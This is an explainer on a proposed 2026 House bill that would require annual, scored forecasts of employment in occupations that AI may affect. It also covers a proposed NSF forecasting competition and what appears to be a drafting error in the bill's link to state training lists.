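The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a June 2026 House draft that has not become law, would have the labor secretary choose at least 15 occupations that AI may affect. Every year, the BLS commissioner or another body, possibly the hub, would forecast employment in each occupation two, four and eight years ahead. The draft would authorise $18 million for this over five years.

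Each forecast would normally be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so about 60% of outcomes should fall within their ranges, or about nine out of 15 occupations. The department would also have to compare the forecasts with a simple benchmark, such as extending the past trend. This test is sensible because the government's existing occupational forecasts have added little predictive value beyond such trend lines, as Anthropic notes in a paper on AI's labour market impacts.

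The draft requires a "proper scoring rule", meaning one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. It doesn't name a rule, but a standard one for a 60% range is:

score = width of the range + 5 × distance between the range and the outcome

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster predicts 90,000 to 110,000 jobs and another predicts 98,000 to 102,000. If the outcome is 105,000, the first scores 20,000 and the second scores 4,000 + (5 × 3,000) = 19,000, which is slightly better. If the outcome is 85,000, the first scores 45,000 and the second scores 69,000, which is much worse because the second forecaster was overconfident.

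The forecasts would exclude future recessions, wars and pandemics, and the secretary would try to adjust the scores if one occurred. After a recession, that would mean deciding how many lost jobs to attribute to it and how many to AI. Most long-range forecasts would not be scored, because the duty to score forecasts ends after ten years. The first report could come about 14 months after enactment, so its eight-year forecasts would run until nine years and two months after enactment. The eight-year forecasts in later annual reports would end after the scoring duty does.

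A separate NSF forecasting competition, with $6 million over five years, would produce results sooner. At least every six months, the NSF would publish new questions and score forecasts on those whose answers are known. It might ask what share of firms will use generative AI by a certain date, or how many mass layoffs employers will attribute to AI. Entrants could win prizes for accuracy or for the quality of their reasoning, and the NSF would have to explain each year whether the results would inform federal forecasts or policy.

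The draft would also require states and local boards to consider the evidence when they update their lists of in-demand occupations, which help determine what training WIOA pays for. But this requirement refers only to the part of the draft that covers the hub and federal data, and the occupational forecasts are in another part. This appears to be a drafting slip. Unless Congress corrects it, a local board would have to consider the hub's findings on call centres but could ignore the official forecast for customer service jobs.
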